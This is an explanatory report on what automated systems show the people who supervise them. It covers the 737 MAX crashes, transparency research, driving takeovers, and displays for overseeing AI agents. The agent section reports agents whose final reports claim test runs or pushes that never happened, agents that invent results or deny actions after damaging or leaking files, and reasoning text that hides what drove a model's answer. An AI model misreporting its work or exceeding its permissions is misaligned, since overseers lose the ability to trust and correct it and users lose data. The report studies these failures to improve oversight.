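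The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how the software worked. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the angle was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a tail surface that sets the aircraft's trim (its tendency to pitch up or down). It acted only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted.

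Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the measured angle was still too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. Once the flaps were up again, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it every time, but the last few corrections were too small.

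When MCAS activates repeatedly, small shortfalls in the pilot's corrections add up. According to AirlineRatings, MCAS could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees per activation at low speed. If a pilot reverses only 2 degrees each time, after five activations the stabilizer is 2.5 degrees further toward nose-down, the same as if one full activation had gone uncorrected. The pauses between activations may also have disguised the fault. Boeing expected pilots to recognize continuous stabilizer movement, but this movement stopped whenever they corrected it, so each correction could look successful.

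The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators found no guidance on MCAS in the flight manuals or pilot training, and that this made it harder for crews to respond. The cockpit also lacked a warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, because Boeing had not enabled it correctly. The Lion Air crew did get warnings that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, and the captain's control column shook to signal a stall. The same false reading caused all of these, but nothing in the cockpit showed that.

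The missing warning might not have saved the flight, because it would not have revealed that MCAS was moving the stabilizer, and one more checklist could have delayed the crew. It would probably have been more useful the day before, when the same aircraft flew with the same fault. Without the warning, that crew couldn't report the sensor disagreement to the engineers.

The earlier crew landed safely. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain cut power to the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again and the crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight. They had learned which system to disable, but not why it was misbehaving.

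The Ethiopian crew also discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. By then, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. But the switches also disconnect the pilots' own electric trim, and the stabilizer was still too far toward nose-down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The data include two short electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the power was probably back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

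Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize unwanted trim movements and correct them. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but didn't simulate the false airspeed and altitude readings or the shaking control column that a faulty sensor would also cause. AirlineRatings adds that Boeing didn't test repeated activations and assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. The investigators' slides, transcribed in *Nine factors that contributed to Lion Air 737 MAX crash* (2019), connect these assumptions to the decision to let MCAS rely on a single sensor. Boeing had judged that a fault would be manageable because pilots would catch it.

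The NTSB saw similarities with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its airspeed probes, and a series of failure messages didn't help the crew connect the symptoms to the cause or find the right procedure. The board recommended diagnostic tools that show pilots which action is most urgent when several warnings appear at once.

After the crashes, Boeing changed the software so that MCAS operates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract with the control column. The FAA explained that MCAS cannot operate if the sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more (Shepardson, 2019). Boeing also updated the manuals and training. The software changes are the stronger protection because they work even if the pilots don't notice the fault.

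### Three levels of transparency

A clearer display can still help people catch errors that software doesn't prevent. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of agent transparency, which describes what an automated system should show its operator. Its three levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and anticipating.

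Suppose a computer recommends a new route for a convoy of robotic vehicles. At the first level, the display shows the machine's current goal and actions, such as the destination and the proposed route. The second level adds the reasoning, for example that the usual road is shorter but a sensor has detected an obstacle there. The third level adds predicted outcomes and their uncertainty, such as the expected arrival time and the chance that the sensor is wrong. An operator who knows that workers cleared the obstacle an hour ago can spot the mistake at the second level, but might accept the route if the display showed only the first.

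In 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues, including Chen, tested the model with people who supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an automated agent recommended one plan and offered a backup. Its first choice was sometimes wrong, so participants had to decide whether to accept it. They worked with the model's first level alone, with the first two, and with all three.

With more transparency, participants were more likely to accept the agent's first choice when it was right and to reject it when it was wrong. Response times and workload did not increase. Trust in the agent also rose, and the improvement in correct rejections suggests that participants were judging its advice better rather than simply accepting more of it.

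The experiment is a limited guide to cockpit displays because its participants compared two plans that stayed on the screen, while a pilot may have to notice an unexpected mode change during a busy approach. Participants also always saw the first level, which displays goals and current actions, so the experiment shows the value of adding reasoning and predictions but not the value of the first level itself.

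More information can also make an operator perform worse. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes experiments with RoboLeader, software that suggested new routes for a convoy when something unexpected happened. The operator supervised a ground robot, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats around their own vehicle. Short text explanations of RoboLeader's reasoning reduced misuse, but superfluous information worsened performance. Operators' video game experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling their attention also affected results, so the best amount of detail may differ from person to person.

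Chen's group was testing its own model, so outside evidence is especially useful. In 2022, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and found mostly promising effects on awareness and performance, without a general increase in workload. But the experiments differed a good deal in the information displayed and the tasks people did, so they don't establish which information produces the benefit.

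In a study published in 2021, Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson tested transparency with licensed operators in full-scale nuclear power plant simulators. They concluded that transparency may be less useful for agent-like automation, which takes on larger parts of an operator's work, than for conventional industrial controls, even though the case for transparency is often made for agents in particular. A display that shows an operator what one automatic valve is doing may not work as well for a system that manages a whole procedure.

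These results support briefly explaining a recommendation to someone who has time to consider it. They give less support for adding detail to a display that an operator must watch while doing other work.

### Why seeing an error is not enough

In 2014, Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out three requirements for people and machines that work together. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan its own. Directability means each can influence what the other does, which an operator needs in order to correct an error after seeing it.

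MCAS was hard for pilots to observe, predict and direct. They could see the trim wheel turn but not which software was turning it. The Lion Air crew could not have known that the wheel would move again five seconds after a correction, because their manuals and training didn't describe MCAS. Before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA warned pilots that the nose-down movements could repeat. Both crews could interrupt MCAS only briefly with the trim switches, or disable it with the cutout switches, which also disabled their own electric trim.

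These requirements apply to the machine as well as the operator. In their earlier paper on coactive design, Johnson and colleagues point out that flight automation shares responsibility with pilots but has no awareness of them. MCAS paused when the pilots made trim inputs, but it didn't treat repeated inputs as evidence that its own information might be wrong. A designer could make the machine stop or change its behavior after two or three such corrections.

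Correction also takes time. An operator can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act + time for the machine to respond < time available

At Bangalore, the crew noticed the problem, but the engines could not speed up enough from idle in the 10 seconds left. An earlier warning, a machine that responds faster, or a control that works without a diagnosis helps in such cases. In the simulated flight to San Francisco, seven of the 20 pilots did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode after the aircraft had locked on to the runway signals. Air traffic control might order such a change to avoid a collision, leaving no time to look up the procedure.

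A detection rate can therefore overstate how much protection an operator provides. If operators notice 80% of a machine's errors but correct only half of those in time, they stop 40% of all the errors. In the worked example on when a machine should ask, the machine waits for an answer, so a person who notices an error can always stop it. But an aircraft keeps flying while its pilots think, so they may notice an error too late to correct it.

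### The least a display should show

The evidence suggests a minimum of six items.

| What the display should show | What can go wrong without it | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Who has control | A pilot pulls the throttles back during an aborted takeoff and the automatic system pushes them forward | Simulator results show that pilots lose track of this, but don't test a better display |
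| Active mode | The Bangalore crew doesn't notice the switch to open descent | Pilots often miss or misread existing mode indications, so merely showing the mode is not enough |
| Present goal | A crew doesn't realize that an old cruising altitude is delaying the descent | Not tested separately, because all participants in the 2016 experiment saw it |
| Next action | The Lion Air crew gets no notice that MCAS will move the stabilizer again | Indirect: showing predicted outcomes along with reasoning improved choices between plans |
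| Distance to the machine's limits | An autopilot hides a growing imbalance until it can no longer correct it | Direct, from a driving simulator |
| Data the machine depends on | MCAS acts on a false angle of attack | Mostly from accident investigations |

A 2007 experiment by Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee supports showing operators a machine's limits. People drove a simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but can brake only so hard. Some drivers had a graphical display of the distance to the car ahead in seconds, the time to a collision and the difference in speed. In traffic, these drivers were more likely to switch the system off before it reached its limit. When the system could not brake hard enough, they braked sooner and more consistently, and had no collisions. A continuous display has an advantage over an alarm here because the driver can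 see the margin shrinking before the system fails.

The evidence for the other five items is weaker. Sarter and Woods showed that pilots lacked information about control, modes and coming actions, but they did not compare displays with and without that information. The 737 MAX investigations give strong reason to show operators when sensors disagree, but a machine that can detect the disagreement can often also stop acting on the bad data. Boeing made that change, and it should come first where it is possible.

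How a display presents these items also matters. It should draw attention to any mode change the operator did not order. When a signal is lost, it should show a warning instead of removing a symbol. When one fault sets off several alarms, it should identify the likely cause or at least the most urgent action. Otherwise, showing all six items could just give a busy operator more to check.

Designers can test a display with the method Sarter and Woods used. Shortly before the machine changes its behavior, they can ask operators what it will do next, without interrupting the simulation. They can also introduce a fault and record whether operators correct it in time. The simulated fault should produce all the symptoms it would produce in service. Boeing's simulator tests left some out.

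### What the US military requires

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Barnes and colleagues quote the interface requirements from the original 2012 version. To help operators make informed decisions about engaging targets, the interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, "provide traceable feedback on system status", and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

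These requirements cover part of the list. Feedback on system status should include the active mode and who has control, and could include the current goal. But the wording doesn't specifically require showing the next action, the distance to the system's limits or the data it depends on. A weapon could therefore show that it was working normally without revealing that it was about to select a target based on one doubtful sensor.

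The procedures for switching functions on and off provide some directability, but an off switch may not be enough. On the 737 MAX, cutting the electric trim left the Ethiopian crew with an aircraft that was hard to control. The 2012 directive partly addresses this by also setting a fallback. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses communications, it must not select and engage targets that an authorized person had not already selected.

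The department most recently replaced the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. On July 24, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending.

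More specific wording would help, but the 737 MAX suggests it would not be enough. US rules for airliners already required warnings that let a crew identify a problem and decide what to do, even when several warnings appear at once. MCAS still met all the certification requirements while relying on one sensor, because the safety assessment used Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to develop methods for checking such assumptions and to make manufacturers use them. Under a similar requirement in Directive 3000.09, trained operators would face realistic faults, with every accompanying alarm, before the department accepted that they could supervise the weapon.

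## What should an AI agent show the person who checks its work?

Pilots watch their aircraft's automation while it works, but someone who gives a task to an AI agent often does something else and returns when the agent has finished, perhaps after hundreds of steps. That person has to judge the result from what the agent's software displays, and the agent wrote much of the displayed text.

### What present agents show

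*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven agents from 2024 and 2025 that operate a computer by clicking and typing, such as OpenAI's Operator. The displays it lists include the agent's overall plan, current action, reasoning, next step, and whether it is still running. An agent may also ask permission before a high-impact action or let the user return to an earlier step. Coding agents also show the changes to each file and usually finish with a written report.

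Each display can reveal some errors and hide others:

| Display | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A misunderstood goal or a missing step | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and steps the agent later drops |
| Trace of actions | A wrong website, a failed command, an action outside the task | Side effects of a command, and places where the agent never looked |
| Reasoning text | A mistaken assumption that the agent writes down | Influences on the answer that it doesn't write down |
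| File changes | A wrong edit or deletion in the files the view covers | Changes to other files, and private data that the agent read or sent |
| Permission prompt | A command that looks dangerous | Harm from a script behind a harmless-looking command |
| Final report | An answer that is implausible or doesn't fit the request | Work that the agent reported but didn't do |

A careful person could compare several displays, because one often has information that another hides, but that can take longer than doing the task by hand.

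### Three studies of people checking a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 participants who worked at a large technology company. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which works in a web browser and records its actions as text and screenshots.

In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once with the standard trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

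Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and reading it didn't always help. When one agent ordered a pizza with side dishes, its trace recorded three items in the cart. The participant believed the trace, but the cart held only two.

The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a short text with links to supporting screenshots. The third was a checklist of what a right answer required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. With each display, participants judged three finished tasks, two of which had wrong answers. Participants always had access to the full trace.

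| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with linked screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst. It makes sensible steps easy to see, but an agent can follow them and still misread a price. A list of requirements directs attention to the answer instead.

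People caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart and 15 of 23 with the checklist. Even if the judgments were independent, the true difference could range from about 2 percentage points in the flowchart's favor to 54 in the checklist's. The two displays also had different tasks, so the checklist tasks may have been easier.

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the full trace and compared this new design with the standard display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the standard display, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display and accepted two more right answers with the new design.

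When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new design, compared with 271 with the old one, but the confidence interval for this difference includes zero. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new design, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The confidence interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

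The checklist's green check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist still showed a check mark. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays.

These samples are too small to rank the designs. Catching 13 of 24 errors is consistent with a true detection rate from about 35% to 72%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same few people judged the same few tasks. But the studies show that people can miss important errors even when they can see the whole trace, and the participants' explanations suggest why.

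### Trace viewers

Two newer prototypes make traces easier to search. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram with failed actions in red. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about recorded traces. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with an ordinary text log, and VibeTrace cut the time per question from 100 seconds to 44.

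*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a viewer that separates reasoning, tool calls and output files, and shows how long the agent spent on each activity. Eight participants took 90 seconds per question with it, compared with 145 with the agent's standard viewer. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, though one participant's score of 50% with the standard viewer accounts for some of the gain.

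These improvements are large, but the task was easier than supervision, because a question about the cause of an error tells the reader that there is one. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants had to decide whether anything was wrong, and better navigation didn't help them catch more wrong answers. Red markings have a similar limit, because they show commands that failed. If an agent estimates a ticket price and carries on, no command fails, so nothing is marked.

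### Why permission prompts inform badly

A permission prompt should be easier to check than a trace because it concerns a single action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that, as of April 2026, 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial or public use asked for approval during a task. The paper notes that one user request, such as reorganizing a program's login code, can produce dozens of prompts.

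Most testers in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment approved a planted command even though its text was clearly dangerous. Many real approval prompts are harder to judge, even for an attentive person, because they show the command but not what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they analyzed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The reports described agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so.

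In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, edited it, and searched it for the old and new words. The code would change one word in one file, which a before-and-after view would have made obvious. The prompt also included an option to stop being asked about that editing command in future.

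A short command can be just as hard to judge. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. Building a program can also run code from outside components, and a malicious one may read the user's login keys while the prompt shows only an ordinary build command.

Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 cases, and automatic approval contributed to 80. Clearer prompts would not have directly helped where nobody saw a prompt, but Zhong and colleagues argue that people switch prompts off partly because they are frequent and hard to understand. These counts don't show how often each problem occurs, because dramatic failures are more likely to be reported publicly.

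Showing the person only the changed project files would not be enough either. Of the cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files outside the project, such as system settings, personal documents and passwords.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that shows the user how an agent's work affected the files instead of listing the agent's commands. It holds all of the agent's changes in a separate area while the agent works. The user then sees which files the agent created, altered, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. A leaked password can't be undone this way, so YoloFS prompts the user for permission before the agent reads a sensitive file.

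YoloFS also lets the agent inspect and undo the effects of each command. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job. YoloFS still held those changes back for the final review, where the user would have to spot them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual prompts and needed the user less. YoloFS can't hold back an email or a payment, because neither is a change to a file.

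For actions that do need approval beforehand, *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes that trusted software write the approval prompt from the action itself, not from the agent's description of it. The approval would cover only that exact action, much as European payment rules tie an approval code to one payee and amount.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that practitioners understand an agent mainly through what they can see and review, and are less sure what data it uses and how it makes decisions. They recommend that prompts show an action's consequences and whether the user can reverse it. They also recommend letting users reject one action without ruling out the whole approach. Otherwise, a developer who stops an agent from deleting a file may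 not know whether it will look for another way to delete it.

### Whether an agent's report matches its actions

The agent's final report is the easiest display to read, but experienced users distrust it. Before building VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users, who questioned agent-written summaries and preferred records of observable actions.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compared coding agents' plans and final reports with the tool calls that the software had logged. It used a public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions, most of them with Claude Code. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven, and a typical report made four claims. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a report that covered them all would repeat the log.

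False claims are a bigger problem. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no push command.

It is hard to say how common this is. A human coder checked 99 of the claims that simple text matching couldn't settle and found a supporting action for only 36. The supported share of all claims is probably higher, because these were the harder ones to match. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had done the matching, accepted 66 of the same 99, so a small AI model may be too lenient to check an agent's report for the user.

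Plans are also an unreliable guide to what an agent did. Agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the code when an agent had departed further from its plan, so departures were not a sign of bad work. An alarm at every departure would mostly distract developers.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that reports resembled the plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. They reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Each report's score was

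share of the report's sequence found in the plan − share found in the log

A positive score means the report resembles the plan more than the work. Scores rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55.

Part of this pattern is built into the measure. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the score can't be above zero. When the agent departs from the plan, the score can be positive but doesn't have to be, and in sessions with large departures the typical score was positive. This is some evidence that an agent's report can describe what the agent planned instead of what it did, though the scores are coarse because a typical report has only four claims.

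An agent's account can also be wrong after it has done damage. In 68% of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it recognized the harm and apologized, and in 11% it gave a false account, for instance by inventing test results. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action.

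### Whether reasoning text reflects what drove the answer

In their model of transparency, Chen and colleagues recommend showing a machine's reasoning as well as its actions. That helps an operator only if the displayed reasoning is what led to the action. An AI model's reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what it writes before giving an answer, and users may see only a summary of it. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any recorded reasoning text, and the typical passage was 40 characters long.

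Earlier experiments gave reasons to doubt that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Researchers slipped a hint into a question and checked whether the model acknowledged using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models acknowledged using the hint less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backward from the hint to produce an intermediate value that would lead to 4, but its text read like an ordinary calculation.

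One response to such results is that the problems were too easy. If a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, the text may only justify an answer it has already reached. On harder problems the model needs the text, so the text should reveal more of how it reached its answer.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this in October 2026 with tasks that included difficult medical diagnoses. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without reasoning text. Then they compared its answers with and without one fact about the patient. If the model gives the right diagnosis in a share a of attempts with the fact and a share b without it, the fact influenced at least

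(a − b) ÷ a

of the right answers. A model that is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it owes at least a fifth of its right answers to that fact.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning text almost never mentioned either influence. A model can need to write out its reasoning for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, while another fact affects the answer without appearing in the text.

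The experiments used four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, so the figures may not hold for the strongest agents. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning text to reveal more when a model needs many consecutive steps to work through the relevant matter. They cite 2025 work in which monitors that read reasoning text were very good at catching models that cheated on coding tasks. A person reading the text is therefore more likely to find a long, deliberate scheme than a subtle bias.

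Even accurate text may not show which parts deserve attention. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning mattered by restarting the model 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark made no difference, but the second, which led the model to a wrong sign, raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

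The two sentences looked equally important, and AI judges that read the text missed many of the steps that mattered. The experiment used small models and mathematics problems and didn't test human readers. But a person who skims an agent's reasoning would face the same difficulty.

Reasoning text is still worth reading for problems the agent admits. If an agent writes that it couldn't find a price and will estimate it, the user knows to check that price. The user learns much less when the agent mentions no problems.

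### What the display should contain

A display helps most by adding evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. In the pizza order, showing the cart would have exposed the false count in the trace. When an agent claims that all tests pass, the software can show the logged test run and its output, or a notice that it recorded no test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claims about results when the log contains no action that verified them. This would catch a claimed test run that never happened, though not a defect that the tests miss.

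A checklist should mark a requirement as met only when something other than the agent's own text confirms it. Otherwise the checklist may repeat the agent's mistake and make it more convincing, as may have happened in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

The display should also list assumptions that could change the answer. Participants in the second study praised these lists, and two used them to find errors. Asking the user about every small choice would be a nuisance, but the agent can record the choices it made. In the final study, three participants disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions and would have changed them. A display could let users change an assumption and have the agent redo the affected part.

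Along with its assumptions, the agent should list what it looked for and didn't find. One participant preferred the checklist because the other two displays gave an impression of confidence that the results didn't justify. The agent should also say whether it found evidence that a requirement wasn't met or found no evidence either way. For the aquarium question, a good report would give the estimated saving and link to the official price page. It would also state two points the user could check in a minute: that the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington, and that it estimated the child's price because it couldn't find one.

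These recommendations are based mostly on how people explained their mistakes and on known gaps in agents' accounts. No experiment has yet shown that people catch more errors with a display that has all these features.

Finally, the display should show whether the user can undo an action, because a missed error matters more when it can't be reversed. Where the outcome of file damage was known, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were at least partly permanent. Few actions need a special warning, since only 0.3% of tool calls in the coding sessions, or roughly one for every five sessions, matched a list of irreversible commands such as recursive deletion. Warnings this rare can be detailed, naming the files that will be lost and stating whether a backup exists. But the list would miss an irreversible action inside a script, so here too the software has to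 look at an action's effects.

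## How much time does a person need to take control back?

A person reviewing an AI agent's finished work can usually take as long as the review needs, but a driver who gets a takeover request has limited time because the car is still moving toward whatever it can't handle. Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars, and much of this work concerns eyes-off driving (SAE level 3), in which the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request.

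### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is answering a message on a phone when the car detects roadworks ahead and sounds a takeover request. The driver has to notice the sound, look up, put the phone down, and get their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. They also have to understand the reason for the request, decide whether to brake or change lanes, do it, and then steady the car. Some steps overlap, since a driver can study the road while reaching for the wheel.

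Takeover time usually means the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Many experimenters count an input once the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel. This measure leaves out the last step, steadying the car, and can't show whether the driver understood the scene before acting.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that drivers need about the same time to get their hands and feet in place in different traffic situations. Most of the difference in takeover time between situations must therefore come from how long drivers take to understand what is happening and decide what to do.

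### What 129 studies found

The largest collection of measurements is in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. The operator in the Tempe crash looked up only about a second before the impact.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the averages differed between experimental conditions, not how much individual drivers differed. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

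To find causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device instead of none | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
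| Takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five studies or fewer. Age had no clear effect, even though some experiments compared people aged about 20 with people aged about 70. One explanation is that older drivers react more slowly but are more cautious, so they take over promptly even when they don't have to.

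A handheld device slows a takeover because the driver has to put it down first. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms from another task to the wheel took longer than noticing and processing the takeover request. They recommend banning handheld activities wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted screen as a safer option.

The practice effect suggests that 2.72 seconds underestimates how long ordinary owners need. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through several conditions, so many of the times came from people who had already taken over once, minutes earlier. An owner who has to take over once a month is more like a participant on the first trial.

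Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. But the drivers were trained testers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure doesn't show that a driver who has been reading would be as quick.

### Why a short average does not make a short budget safe

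Drivers take longer when they have longer. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, gave the average takeover time for the four most common time budgets:

| Time budget | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

The drivers in the first row responded quickly because they had to, so their times don't show that a 3-second budget leaves nearly 2 seconds to spare. Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. When they have time, people check their mirrors, adjust their position in the seat and look at the traffic before they touch the controls. With a short budget they skip some of this, and several experiments found that hurried drivers responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

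The averages also leave out the worst cases. Some participants never responded, so they had no takeover time to include in the published means. And in an experiment where the car reaches an obstacle after 5 seconds, takeover times longer than that can't be recorded.

Even among drivers who respond, some take much longer than the average. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Takeover times usually have a long tail on the slow side. If these followed a log-normal distribution, which is a common distribution with such a tail, about one driver in 12 would take more than 7 seconds and one in 80 more than 10. These drivers were in no hurry, so some could have been faster. Still, a time budget that suits the average driver can be too short for many others, and the slow drivers are the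 ones who crash. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

### How long should the budget be?

Liang and colleagues review experiments whose recommended time budgets for taking back control range from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice, but the 2013 experiment that popularized it found that drivers given that much time had poor situation awareness.

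These recommendations depend heavily on which time budgets the experimenters tested. In eight of the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, or longer. Comparing 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better without showing that it is enough. One of the few experiments to test much longer budgets went up to 60 seconds and found 10 acceptable. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

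Liang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed budget with an adaptive one:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is extra time for steadying the car, allowing for errors in the prediction and avoiding panic. Across the ten studies that reported takeover times, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of that. Most of those budgets were the longest tested, so 6 seconds may be too little. On these figures, a driver predicted to need 4.3 seconds should get a little over 10 seconds.

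The prediction could use sensors on the wheel and pedals, or a camera that detects where the driver is looking. A very early request may also cause problems, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore expect results to improve as the time budget grows and then get worse. They describe this curve only in outline, and no one has measured where it peaks.

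An adaptive time budget also works only if the car identifies the problem early enough. The car can give the driver more time before a motorway exit on its map, but not when a tire falls off a truck.

### After the hands are back on the wheel

A driver can respond within the time allowed and still drive badly for a while. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds, the automation switched off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers in both conditions needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane. When the switch-off came at regular intervals, so that drivers could predict it, they steered more steadily after about the first 10 seconds and looked more consistently at the road ahead.

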